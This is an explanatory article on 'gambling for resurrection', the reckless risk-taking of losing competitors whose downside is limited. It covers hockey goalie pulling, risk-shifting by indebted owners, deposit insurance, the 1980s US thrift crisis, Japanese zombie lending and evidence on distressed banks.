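# Gambling for resurrection: why losing competitors with limited downside take reckless risks

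## What is gambling for resurrection?

Gambling for resurrection means taking a bet with a poor average outcome because it is the only way to recover from a losing position and others will bear much of the loss if it fails. The standard example is a bank that has already lost its owners' money and keeps lending, at greater risk than before, with deposits that a public insurer will have to repay. By 1990 economists were using the term for the behavior of failing American savings institutions, and political scientists soon applied it to leaders at war. Contests that reward only the winner create a similar incentive, since a competitor who is behind can benefit from taking a bad bet even though nobody else will cover the loss.

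Pulling the goalie in ice hockey is a familiar example of a related gamble. In a 1931 playoff game, the Boston Bruins were a goal down to the Montreal Canadiens with a minute to play when their coach, Art Ross, replaced his goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. Nobody scored again and Boston lost, but other coaches adopted the move. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) calculated its odds from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has about a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team removes its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%, so on average it concedes more goals than it scores.

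Teams play for points in the standings, however. A win is worth two points, a loss in normal time is worth none, and a draw at the end of normal time is worth about 1.5 on average, because either side may then win in overtime. At Asness and Brown's scoring rates, a team that is one goal down with ten seconds left can expect about 0.010 points if it keeps its goalkeeper on the ice and 0.030 if it takes him off. Taking him off helps because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. The same move would be foolish for the team that is one goal up. Scoring again would add nothing to its two points, conceding would lose it about half a point, and an empty net makes conceding more than six times as likely.

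Asness and Brown calculate that an ice hockey team one goal down should remove its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two down with 13 minutes left. Coaches mostly wait until the last minute or so. Other models that the two review put the best moment anywhere from about a minute and a half to eight minutes before the end, but all of them put it earlier than coaches do. The best moment also depends on how likely the team is to recover with its goalkeeper still on. If goals were half as frequent, a team one down should remove its goalkeeper with more than twelve minutes left, because waiting would be even less likely to rescue it.

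### Spread, average and convex payoffs

Risk here means the spread of possible outcomes, which is separate from their average, although in everyday speech a "risky" move is often just a bad one. A coin toss for 0 or 100 has the same average as a guaranteed 50 but a much wider spread. A lottery ticket combines a wide spread with a poor average. A broad holding of shares has a wider spread than a savings account and has usually had a better average. Removing the goalkeeper widens the spread of final scores and worsens the average score.

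Whether an actor should welcome a wider spread of outcomes depends on how outcomes are rewarded. A payoff is convex if a good surprise adds more to it than a bad surprise of the same size takes away. Suppose someone receives whatever part of a project's result exceeds 100, and nothing if the result falls short. A project certain to yield 100 gives them nothing. One that yields 80 or 120 with equal chances has the same average result but gives them 0 or 20, an average of 10. If the spread widens to 60 or 140, their average reward rises to 20. Even a worse project that yields 50 or 130, averaging only 90, gives them 15 on average, so they will prefer it to the certain 100. Someone entitled to a tenth of every result would prefer the certain project, expecting 10 from it and 9 from the worse one.

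A payoff *f* is convex if E[*f*(X)] ≥ *f*(E[X]) for any uncertain outcome X, meaning that the average reward is at least as large as the reward for the average outcome. If the inequality is reversed, the payoff is concave, and spread in the outcomes lowers its owner's average reward.

Many payoffs are convex in one region and concave in another. Near the end of a hockey game, a goal is worth a point and a half in the standings to a team that is one behind and nothing to a team that is one ahead. The same coach, with the same temperament, should therefore seek variance when trailing and avoid it when leading. Whether a bet is bad also depends on the unit used to measure it. Removing the goalkeeper worsens the trailing team's expected goal difference but raises its expected points, and this harms nobody because goals have almost no value of their own. When a bank makes a bet that loses money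 on average but benefits its owners, someone else bears the loss.

### Three sources of the payoff

The classic source of limited downside is debt that the owner need not repay in full. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose what they put in, but its creditors cannot pursue them for the rest. Jensen and Meckling (1976) point out that this does not remove the risk of loss but "merely shifts it" to the creditors. In their example, an entrepreneur with $10,000 of his own in a firm wants to borrow $100 million. Nobody will lend on those terms, because he would have a strong incentive to choose ventures with enormous payoffs and tiny chances of success. They compare him to a poker player who plays on borrowed money and can lose only a small stake of his own.

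A contest, or tournament, that rewards only the winner limits the downside in a similar way. Even a close second gets nothing, so a competitor who is already losing has little more to lose by falling further behind. The hockey team is in this position, even though it has no creditors and nobody else bears its loss.

Political leaders may face the same bend if defeat of any size costs them their office or worse. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, model a leader who cares only about staying in power and who does so if more than half of a group of supporters approves of a war's outcome. The leader's chance of survival follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat for very bad outcomes, rises steeply in the middle, and flattens again for good ones. A wider spread of possible outcomes therefore helps a leader on the lower part of the curve and hurts one on the upper part. Leaders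 in the model choose only among gambles with the same average outcome, which isolates the effect of spread. The assumption that leaders care only about office is strong, and the argument weakens the more they also care about what happens to the country.

Debt is the only one of these three situations that involves limited liability in the legal sense. A losing government harms others, its soldiers first of all, but no statute caps what its leader can suffer; the leader just has nothing left to lose. In a pure contest, no one else bears the losses. The difference matters in practice because a rule that makes owners put more of their own money at risk will make a bank more cautious but won't change how a hockey team plays.

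### Where the idea and the name came from

The idea came out of the theory of corporate debt, before it had its current name. In 1972 Eugene Fama and Merton Miller published a numerical example of an investment that sets the interests of shareholders against those of bondholders. A year later, in their work on option pricing, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes argued that the shareholders of an indebted company in effect hold an option. When the debt falls due, they can buy the company back from its lenders by paying the sum owed, or walk away. Robert Merton then showed that this option becomes more valuable as the spread of the company's possible results widens.

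Jensen and Meckling pointed out that an owner could promise lenders a safe project, sell them bonds priced for that project, and then switch to a riskier one. The owner could gain even if the riskier project was worth less in total, provided the lenders' loss exceeded the fall in total value. Economists call this risk-shifting, which means raising the risk of a firm's assets so that the owners gain at the expense of creditors, insurers or the public. Jensen and Meckling added that lenders who expect the switch will pay less for the bonds, so the owner bears the cost of his own incentive to switch.

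Deposit insurance weakens that check, since depositors who are sure of repayment have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money. Merton's 1977 paper *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* applied the same mathematics to the insurer's guarantee. The guarantee works like an option to sell the bank's assets to the insurer for the amount the bank owes, and that option too is worth more when the assets are riskier.

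American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and made long-term home loans at fixed rates, so the surge in interest rates of 1979–81 caused them heavy losses. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991) reports that 85% of the roughly 3,750 federally insured thrifts lost money in 1981, and that the industry as a whole had no net worth at market prices. Supervisors closed or merged some of the worst thrifts but let many other insolvent ones stay open, a policy known as forbearance.

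The economist Edward Kane gave these institutions their nickname in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (1987), which described "zombie" thrifts and an industry divided into the living and the living dead. Popik's *Zombie Bank* reproduces a 2009 New York Times column in which the lexicographer Jesse Sheidlower traces the usage to that article. Later in 1987, Kane's *No Room for Weak Links in the Chain of Deposit Insurance Reform* counted hundreds of financial institutions in this state. His *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (1989) described the "endgame gambles" that failing institutions made while officials looked on.

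It is less clear who first used the phrase "gambling for resurrection." Romer and Weingast, whose paper dates from a May 1990 conference, put it in quotation marks and treat it as already in use. They give the standard account of the mechanism. If an insolvent thrift's investments failed, its owners had little or nothing left to lose, and the insurer, backed by the taxpayer, covered the losses. If the investments paid off, the owners kept the gains and the thrift might become solvent again. The phrase had reached the study of war by 1994, through Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, which analyses how citizens can control a head of state who knows more than they do about a foreign intervention.

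*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) describes the bad bet with two inequalities. A bank can hold a prudent asset that returns α, or a gambling asset that returns γ with probability θ and β otherwise. The prudent asset returns more on average, α > θγ + (1 − θ)β, but a successful gamble returns more than the prudent asset, γ > α. In the paper's model, the regulator closes every bank that cannot repay its depositors, so there are no zombie banks, but a solvent bank may still gamble if the prudent asset earns it too little. Risk-shifting is therefore the broader term, and gambling for resurrection is risk-shifting by a bank that is already insolvent or nearly so.

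### What the term leaves out

Gambling for resurrection comes from a competitor's position rather than a taste for risk. A manager who enjoys risk may gamble with a failing firm for the thrill, but he should also take risks when he is winning. Goemans and Fey stress this distinction when they contrast their model with that of Downs and Rocke, in which leaders are either adventurous or timid. The leaders in Goemans and Fey's model have no such trait, and a change of fortune is enough to make them cautious, much as the hockey coach puts his goalkeeper back on the ice once the scores are level.

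Gambling for resurrection also differs from misjudging the odds. A manager who puts money into a hopeless project because he believes it is sound has made an error, and better information might stop him. Someone gambling for resurrection may already know the odds. Jensen and Meckling's owner understands that the second project is worth less, and Goemans and Fey's leaders hide nothing from each other or from their supporters. Telling such people that the bet is bad on average will not change their minds, because the average outcome is not what they receive. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, since desperate people are also prone to wishful thinking.

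Cutting costs counts as gambling for resurrection only if it adds risk. A struggling airline that skips engine inspections is gambling, because it makes a crash more likely and its passengers bear part of the risk. Closing the staff canteen also saves money, but it doesn't make a crash more likely. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, list closing branches, reducing staff and lowering dividends among the measures that distressed American banks resort to. These measures are signs of weakness, but they aren't gambles.

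### Why failure is not proof

A collapsed bank or a lost war does not prove that those in charge were gambling. Rising interest rates had wiped out the thrifts' net worth by 1981, before most of them had any reason to gamble. Romer and Weingast think that gambling may explain much of how the losses grew afterwards, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. Theft can also bring an institution down. Home State Savings Bank in Ohio failed in 1985 mainly because of $145 million in losses on what Kane calls apparently corrupt lending to a single securities firm, and in Maryland insiders' frauds wiped out the net worth of several large thrifts.

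Even among honest banks, looking at failures is a poor way to find gamblers. Suppose that 10 of 100 insolvent banks gamble and the other 90 sit tight, and that the chance of recovery is 30% with a gamble and 10% without one. With these invented numbers, 88 banks fail, of which only seven gambled, and 12 recover, of which three gambled. Gamblers are a tenth of the original banks but a quarter of the survivors, where people will probably mistake their luck for good management. Gamblers will be overrepresented among survivors whenever gambling gives a bank a better chance of recovery than sitting tight.

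Data on actual banks call for similar caution. Ben-David and colleagues studied banks that ranked in the lowest tenth on both capital and a measure of distance from default. These banks were some 18 to 19 percentage points more likely to fail within three years, when the failure rate for all banks was about 2%. Yet on average they raised capital and reduced their risk in the year after they fell into distress. Most evidence of gambling has to come from before the end, from what the actor chose when safer options were available and what it stood to gain or lose from each option. Brewer (1992) accordingly looked for thrifts' risk-taking in the interest rates they had to pay on large deposits and in their share returns.

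## When do owners with limited liability prefer a worse bet?

Whether a bank's owners gain from a bad bet depends on how much of their own money is left in the bank. Suppose a bank owes its creditors 100 and can take a bet that adds 35 to its assets with probability 0.2 and removes 25 with probability 0.8. On average the bet costs 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 35 = 13. Afterward, the bank pays its creditors 100, or everything it has if that is less, and the owners keep the rest. Assume for now that the owners care only about their average payoff.

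If the bank has assets of 95 and does nothing, the creditors get 95 and the owners get nothing. If it bets and wins, its assets rise to 130 and the owners keep 30. If it loses, its assets fall to 70 and the owners get nothing, as they would have without the bet. The bet is worth 0.2 × 30 = 6 to the owners. The creditors receive 100 one time in five and 70 otherwise, an average of 76, so they lose 19 on average. The bet loses 13 on average, which is the creditors' loss minus the owners' gain.

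Owners of a bank with assets of 130 would refuse the same bet. They have 30 if they wait, while betting gives them 65 or 5, an average of 17. Even a failed bet would leave the bank with 105, enough to pay the creditors in full, so the owners bear the whole average loss of 13.

### The range in which owners bet

If the bank's assets, *A*, are between 100 and 125, the owners have *A* − 100 when they wait. A successful bet leaves them with *A* + 35 − 100, or *A* − 65, and a failed bet leaves them with nothing, so betting gives them 0.2 × (*A* − 65) on average. This exceeds *A* − 100 when *A* is below 108.75. If *A* is below 100, waiting gives them nothing, while betting is worth something if *A* is above 65. The owners therefore prefer the bet whenever assets are between 65 and 108.75.

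| Assets | Owners, waiting | Owners, betting | Creditors, waiting | Creditors, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 47 |
| 80 | 0 | 3 | 80 | 64 |
| 95 | 0 | 6 | 95 | 76 |
| 105 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 84 |
| 110 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 88 |
| 130 | 30 | 17 | 100 | 100 |

Owners can prefer a bad bet even when the bank is solvent. With assets of 105, the bank can pay its creditors in full and leave its owners 5. If the owners bet, they risk only that 5 to win 35, because the creditors bear any further loss. With a one-in-five chance of winning, the bet is good for the owners even though it is bad for the bank. More generally, suppose a bet wins *g* with probability *p* and could lose more than the owners' stake. The owners will take it when their stake is below *pg*/(1 − *p*), which is 8.75 in this example.

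The size of the loss does not appear in that formula. If a failed bet cost the bank 60 instead of 25, the average cost would rise from 13 to 41, but the owners would still bet at any level of assets up to 108.75. They can lose only what they have in the bank, so once a loss is large enough to wipe them out, making it larger does not deter them.

The temptation also ends when a firm is so deep in debt that even winning the bet would not rescue it. A bank with assets of 60 would reach only 95 by winning, and its owners would still get nothing. They have no financial reason to take the bet or to refuse it. A longer shot could tempt them again. Suppose a bank with assets of 50 can make a bet that adds 70 with probability 0.1 and loses 25 otherwise. This bet loses 15.5 on average, more than the original one, but it gives the owners an average of 2 instead of nothing. As a bank's assets fall further,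 only bets with larger prizes can help its owners, and such prizes usually come at longer odds.

An owner's dislike of risk matters only while the bank is solvent. Suppose the bank owes 100. With assets of 105, a cautious owner might prefer a certain 5 to a one-in-five chance of 40, even though the gamble pays 8 on average. With assets of 95, the owner gets nothing without the gamble and has a one-in-five chance of 30 with it, so even a very cautious owner should take it. Managers may be less willing to gamble, because they can lose their reputations as well as their jobs if the bank fails spectacularly.

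### Future profits as something to lose

The owners in the example consider only the money in the bank today. A bank that stays open can also expect future profits, and the present value of those profits is its franchise value. Hellmann and colleagues describe franchise value as intangible capital that can substitute for ordinary capital, because a bank that gambles and fails loses both.

Suppose the owners keep the franchise, worth *F*, only if the bank ends with assets of at least 100. With assets of 105, waiting now gives them 5 + *F* and betting gives them 0.2 × (40 + *F*). If *F* is 10, waiting is worth 15 and betting is worth 10, so they refuse a bet they would have taken without the franchise. The owners of a solvent bank with assets *A* below 108.75 will refuse whenever *F* exceeds 108.75 − *A*, which is 3.75 when assets are 105.

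If a bank is already insolvent, franchise value instead makes the bet more attractive. Owners of a bank with assets of 95 lose the franchise value, *F*, if they wait, and keep it only if the bet succeeds. With *F* at 10, the bet is worth 8 to them instead of 6. A valuable franchise also makes owners' behavior change abruptly at the point of insolvency. If assets are exactly 100, waiting is worth 10 and betting is worth 9, so the owners wait. If assets are 99, waiting is worth nothing and betting is worth 8.8, so they bet.

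That jump assumes that the supervisor closes every insolvent bank. Suppose the supervisor would overlook a shortfall of 5 but would close the bank if its assets fell to 70. A bank with assets of 95 could then keep its franchise by waiting. With *F* at 10, its owners would prefer to wait, because waiting would be worth 10 to them and betting only 8. Forbearance could therefore keep a bank from betting for a time, but it also leaves the bank open and able to bet later.

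Some future profits do more than others to keep a bank from gambling. Herring and Vankudre (1987), in *Growth Opportunities and Risk-Taking by Financial Intermediaries*, point to growth opportunities that an institution cannot turn into cash when it is in distress. In their model, institutions with few of these opportunities relative to their total assets are much more likely to take reckless risks. If owners could sell a valuable branch network as the bank declined and keep the money, the prospect of losing it would not deter them.

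Hellmann and colleagues argue that opening banking to more competition makes gambling more attractive by lowering profits and therefore franchise values. A bank that intends to gamble also has reason to offer slightly higher interest than its prudent rivals, because every deposit it attracts gives it more money to gamble with.

Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2014), in *Franchise Value and Risk-Taking in Modern Banks*, ask why many banks with exceptionally valuable franchises lost heavily on new financial instruments in the crisis if this theory is right. In their model, a bank takes risk by borrowing more in order to invest. The worked example fixes the size of the bet, but it is easy to let the size vary. With assets of 105 and a franchise value of 10, the owners refuse the original bet. If they could make it three times as large, winning 105 or losing 75, they would expect 24 from betting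 and 15 from waiting, so they would take it. A given franchise value may therefore deter small gambles but not large ones.

### Shares as an option

Black and Scholes (1973) described the shares of an indebted company as a call option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price. The bank's owners therefore hold the right to buy the bank's assets for the amount of its debt.

Merton (1977), in *On the Pricing of Contingent Claims and the Modigliani-Miller Theorem*, writes the shareholders' and lenders' claims as formulas. If the firm's assets are worth *V* when a debt of 100 falls due, the shareholders receive max(0, *V* − 100) and the lenders receive min(*V*, 100). The two add up to *V*, so if the spread of *V* widens while its average stays the same, the lenders' claim loses whatever the shareholders' claim gains.

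Under the Black–Scholes formula with zero interest, shares in a firm with assets of 95 and a debt of 100 due in one year are worth about 0.4 if the value of its assets has a yearly volatility of 5%. They are worth about 5.5 if the volatility is 20%, and about 13 if, at that same volatility, the debt is due in four years instead of one. Shares in an insolvent firm can therefore have substantial value, and delay adds to it. This is one reason the owners of an insolvent bank gain when a supervisor gives it more time.

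In these calculations the assets are worth 95 whatever their volatility, so the extra spread costs nothing. But the owners of the bank in the example would accept a wider spread even though it costs the bank 13. The option formula explains why owners value spread, but it does not by itself show how much of the firm's value they would destroy to get it.

### Switching to the worse project

In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) explain that owners gain from a worse bet if the lenders lose more than the firm as a whole. For the bank with assets of 95, the lenders lose 19 and the firm loses 13, so the owners gain 6. Economists call a firm's switch from safer to riskier assets "asset substitution", which is a form of risk-shifting.

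The owner gains from switching to the worse bet only if they borrow first and choose the project afterwards, since lenders who already know the project will pay no more than their claim on it is worth. Suppose an owner has assets of 105 and no debt, and sells lenders a promise to repay 100. Lenders who trust the owner to play safe pay 100 for it. If the owner then takes the bet, their shares are worth 8 and they end up with 100 + 8 = 108. Lenders who foresee the bet will pay only 84, which leaves the owner with 84 + 8 = 92. An owner who could make a binding promise not to bet would have 100 + 5 = 105.

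The owner therefore loses 13 by being unable to make a believable promise, and would pay up to that much for a way to make one. Jensen and Meckling use this reasoning to explain why borrowers agree to outside audits and to covenants, which are loan terms that restrict what the borrower may do. Black and Scholes illustrate the need for covenants with a firm whose only assets are shares in another company. The firm could sell the shares and pay out all the proceeds as a dividend, leaving its bondholders with nothing. Bond contracts commonly restrict dividends for this reason, and some also forbid new debt that would rank equally with or ahead of the old.

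Covenants can't fully prevent owners from adding risk. Jensen and Meckling point out that a contract covering every way of doing so would have to regulate most of the firm's operations, and that lenders would almost have to manage the firm themselves. Lenders with that much control could force the firm into projects that are too safe, because they bear the losses but have no share in the largest gains.

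Charging more interest compensates lenders for risk but can also increase it. A bank with assets of 110 and debts of 100 would refuse the bet, because its owners would have 10 by waiting and an average of 9 by betting. If higher interest raised its debts to 102, the bank would take the bet, because its owners would have 8 by waiting and an average of 8.6 by betting. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) uses this effect to help explain why lenders sometimes turn borrowers away instead of charging them a higher rate.

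Debt can also lead owners to reject safe investments that are worth making, a problem that Jensen and Meckling credit Stewart Myers with identifying. Suppose a bank has assets of 90, and its owners could invest 3 of their own money for the bank to receive a certain 8. The bank would then have 98, all of which would go to the creditors, so the owners would lose their 3. They may therefore turn down a sure profit of 5 for the bank, even though they would accept a bet that loses money on average.

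Fama and Miller doubted that the conflict between owners and lenders mattered much in practice. They argued that investments that raise a firm's market value by more than they cost generally make its debts safer too. Jensen and Meckling replied that the importance of the conflict was an empirical question. Fama and Miller's argument is strongest for healthy firms, which have good projects available and plenty of their owners' money at stake, and weaker for firms that have already lost most of that money.

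### Why deposit insurance weakens the check

Lenders can protect themselves through the interest rate only when they make or renew a loan. If a firm borrows for ten years while it is healthy and runs into trouble in the third, its lenders are stuck with the old rate. Many bank depositors, by contrast, can withdraw their money at any time. If uninsured depositors suspected that a bank with assets of 105 was about to take the bet, they would expect the value of their claim to fall from 100 to 84, and would ask for more interest or withdraw their money.

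Insurance promises depositors 100 either way, so the insurer bears the average loss of 16. The insurer could in principle use Merton's method to value the guarantee and charge for it. In the example, a fair premium would be zero if the bank waited and 16 if it bet, which is far more than the 3 the owners stand to gain. But to set that premium, the insurer has to know what the bank will do. Lambert, Noth and Schüwer (2013), in *How do insured deposits affect bank risk?*, note that regulators have only a limited ability to judge risk and charge for it. If cautious and reckless banks pay the same premium, it gives the owners no reason to be cautious.

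Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, observes that the American deposit insurance system seemed to work remarkably well for most of its first fifty years, with major problems appearing only in the early 1980s. Insurance alone cannot explain that timing, so Keeley also considers franchise value, the future profits a bank would lose by failing. Banks had always been able to gamble at the insurer's expense, but growing competition reduced the profits that had given them a reason not to.

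The problem does not require formal deposit insurance either. Hellmann and colleagues find that the main results of their model still hold without it. Depositors who foresee a gamble may demand higher interest but still be unable to prevent it, because the bank chooses its assets after it has their money. Depositors may also expect a government rescue even if the law doesn't promise one. The example suggests that insurance, where it does matter, should matter most for banks with little capital. Lambert and colleagues found that pattern after the United States raised its coverage limit in 2008, though their finding does not settle whether failing banks gamble in general.

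### Harm to strangers

The same arithmetic applies when the losses fall on people who never lent the firm money. A firm or person is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court might award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability exactly like one that causes $30,000. The remaining $70,000 falls on the victims, just as a bank's losses beyond its owners' stake fall on its creditors.

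Shavell argues that people who cannot pay for the harm they might do may take up dangerous activities they would otherwise avoid, and may also take too little care in carrying them out. His example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident would cost $5 billion and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected harm is $50 million, but the company can lose only its $100 million in assets, so its own expected loss is $1 million. It may build the plant when a safer one would be better for everyone else, and it may then spend too little on training the operators.

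People with few assets may take no care at all, because they have little to lose. Suppose a precaution takes $3,000 worth of effort and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5,000 of harm on average, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, which makes people pay for any accident they cause, someone with $30,000 would save only $1,500 on average by taking the precaution, so they would not take it. Only people with more than $60,000 would. In Shavell's model, where people can choose any amount of care, those with very few assets take none, and above a certain level of assets, care rises with wealth.

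A negligence rule gives people a stronger incentive to take precautions than strict liability does, because those who take proper care owe nothing even if an accident happens. Someone with $40,000 who skips the precaution faces an average penalty of $4,000. Under a negligence rule, taking the precaution removes the whole penalty, so it is worth the $3,000 of effort. Under strict liability, it would save only $2,000. People with less than $30,000 would still skip the precaution under a negligence rule. The rule also does little to discourage dangerous activities, since careful operators don't pay for the harm they still cause.

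People with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause have the least reason to buy liability insurance. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. Governments sometimes make such insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this remedy with requiring a minimum level of assets.

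Strangers whom a firm might harm are in a weaker position than its lenders, who can refuse to lend, ask for a higher rate or insist on a covenant. People who live downwind of a chemical plant usually haven't agreed to the risk and aren't paid for it. The plant's owner may ignore them even when the firm is profitable, because a profitable firm can still be too small to pay for a large accident. Losses make the problem worse. If a firm opens with 130 in assets and 100 in debts, its owners could lose up to 30 in a lawsuit. Once its assets have fallen to 95, they have no equity left to lose.

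## Do failing banks and firms actually gamble?

The American thrifts of the 1980s remain the standard example of failing lenders that gambled. At the end of 1982, 415 of them owed more than their tangible assets were worth, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A national commission later estimated that closing those thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their deposit insurer, which was separate from the FDIC, held only $6.3 billion.

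### How insolvent thrifts stayed open

The thrifts' supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, also ran their insurance fund, so it had good reason to put off closures the fund could not pay for. Many officials also believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. The Board cut the net worth it required of a thrift from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in 1980 and 3% in 1982. It also let thrifts report capital they did not have. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss because rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years and meanwhile list the unreported part as an asset.

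Mergers could create capital in much the same way. Suppose a healthy thrift took over a failed one that owed a depositor $100,000 and owned a $100,000 mortgage now worth $80,000. The buyer recorded the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. From July 1982 it could write off the goodwill over as long as 40 years, at $500 a year. It could also count the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over the life of the loan, usually about ten years, at $2,000 a year. Taking on more debts than assets therefore added $1,500 a year to the buyer's reported profit for a decade. By the end of 1983 goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's capital under the Board's rules.

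Under the rules, the Board could not act until a thrift was insolvent by this lenient measure. Only 71 thrifts met that test at the end of 1984, but 695 were insolvent if intangible assets were excluded.

### What the thrifts did with the time

New laws in 1980 and 1982 raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 an account, removed the ceilings on deposit interest and let thrifts lend developers the full appraised value of a project. A thrift could now attract almost any amount of money by paying slightly more than its rivals. Thrifts' assets grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as banks' assets. Empire Savings and Loan of Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million in two years, and failed in March 1984.

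Much of the new money went into loans for buying land and building on it. These loans could look profitable however the project turned out. In an FDIC example, a developer wants to borrow $1 million for two years, with $240,000 in interest and a $40,000 fee. The thrift would lend $1.28 million and pay itself the interest and fee out of the loan, so it could report income before the developer had paid anything. Developers often gave no personal guarantee. Thrifts also invested in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but the FDIC thinks development loans were most likely the main cause of failures after 1982.

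Some of this fits gambling for resurrection well. When interest rates fell in 1983, many thrifts became profitable again, but those still insolvent in tangible terms held 35% of the industry's assets and could grow as freely as the rest. Elijah Brewer and Thomas Mondschean, whose work the FDIC cites, found that thrifts with less capital tended to pay more interest on deposits, even when the deposits were fully insured. Insured depositors don't need compensation for risk, so the likelier explanation is that weak thrifts were offering higher rates to attract money for risky investments.

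Other thrifts were never in a losing position. Regulators granted nearly 500 new charters between 1980 and 1986, and a new owner could turn $2 million of capital into $1.3 billion of assets within a year. An owner with so little at stake has a reason to take risks from the first day, which is risk-shifting but not an attempt at resurrection. Many managers also had no experience of commercial lending and expected property prices to keep rising.

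The final cost was several times the 1983 estimate of $25 billion. The FDIC's history puts it at about $160 billion. Curry and Shibut's later article in the FDIC Banking Review, *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, puts it at $152.9 billion for the 1,043 thrifts that failed from 1986 to 1995, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. Gambling explains only part of the increase. At 9% interest, a $25 billion shortfall grows to about $46 billion in seven years even if nobody takes any risk. The early estimate also covered only thrifts that were already insolvent, and it was made before property prices collapsed in the Southwest.

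High interest rates had hurt mutual savings banks in the same way, and the FDIC, which insured them, let some stay open with too little capital. But it restricted their growth, which left them little new money to gamble with, and it had the funds to close the worst. Their failures cost far less. This comparison comes from the FDIC, which is judging its own work against that of an abolished rival, although the national commission also credited the growth limits.

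### Japan's hopeless borrowers

Japanese banks entered the 1990s with large loans to builders, property companies and retailers, many of them secured on land that had lost much of its value. Suppose a bank has lent a builder 100 at 5% interest, and the builder cannot pay the interest. If the bank forecloses, it will recover 40 and must report a loss of 60, which may take its capital below the legal minimum. So it lends the builder another 5, which the builder hands straight back as interest, a practice bankers call evergreening. The bank now has 5 of income and a loan of 105 that appears to be in good order. The next year it does the same with a slightly larger sum.

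Peek and Rosengren (2005), in *Unnatural Selection*, matched listed Japanese companies with their lenders in the 1990s and found that companies in poor condition were more likely to get additional credit. The pattern was stronger when the bank's reported capital was close to the required minimum, and when bank and borrower belonged to the same corporate group. Group loyalty might explain some of the lending, but not why a bank's own shortage of capital should matter.

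Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, applied the word "zombie" to the borrowers. They counted a company as a zombie if it paid less interest than even the safest borrowers would have had to pay, which suggests that its banks were subsidizing it. By this measure, roughly 30% of the listed companies they studied were zombies in the early 2000s. Industries with more zombies created fewer jobs and had lower productivity, and healthy companies in those industries invested less. The zombies lowered the prices that healthy companies could charge and raised the wages they had to pay.

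Evergreening is not obviously a gamble, because a bank that only wants to hide a loss doesn't need any chance of winning. Suppose that if the bank waits a year, there is a 10% chance that land prices recover and the builder repays all 105, and a 90% chance that the builder wastes more of what it has and the bank recovers only 30. Waiting is then worth 37.5 on average, against 40 from foreclosing now. This meets the definition of a gamble, since the average is poor and the spread is wide. But the bank would have a reason to wait even if it were certain to recover only 37.5, because it would still avoid reporting the loss this year.

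Peek and Rosengren's finding about the capital minimum suggests that the Japanese banks were mainly hiding losses. They were mostly protecting old loans, whereas the fast-growing thrifts used new deposits to seek new risks. Postponement also did a different kind of damage in Japan, much of it to competitors of the borrowers that the banks were keeping in business.

### Looting

In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) argue that some thrift owners were looting their firms, which is simpler than gambling. An owner loots a firm by taking out more than it is worth and leaving its debts to others. Suppose the shares of an honestly run thrift are worth 5, but lax accounting allows the owner to report false profits and pay himself 8. He does better to take the 8, and then he has no interest in whether the thrift's loans are good, because he won't be there to collect on them.

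The construction loans described above were ideal for this because the thrift could book fees and interest as profit immediately, and the owner could withdraw that profit as dividends or salary before the building was finished. The FDIC reports many notorious cases of owners "milking" their institutions in this way, though it also thinks that most thrifts were free of serious fraud.

An owner gambling for resurrection wants the project to succeed and would not fund one that has no chance, whereas a looter would if the accounts showed a profit long enough for him to take it. Hopeless loans combined with generous dividends are therefore better evidence of looting than of gambling. The two can still be hard to tell apart, as in Iceland, where banks refinanced loans to their own owners and other large borrowers after markets turned in August 2007. Baldursson and Portes, whose study Ben-David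 and colleagues review, consider this consistent with gambling for resurrection, but a loan to an owner benefits him even if the bank never recovers.

### What distressed banks do on average

These episodes became famous because they went badly, so they can't show how common gambling is. In *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, the successor to their 2019 paper, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) followed about 15,900 American commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 8,100 in 2005–2014. About 4% of the quarterly observations in the first period and 3% in the second met their definition of distress, which combines low capital with a short distance to default.

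A year later, the average distressed bank had raised its ratio of capital to assets by 0.80 percentage points in the first period and 0.55 in the second, large increases for banks that began below about 6% and 8% respectively. These banks also lowered their deposit rates, the opposite of what the aggressive Texas thrifts did. Their earnings became less volatile, fewer of their loans were in arrears, and they lent less to their own executives. If they had been gambling, they should have kept their capital low and made their assets riskier.

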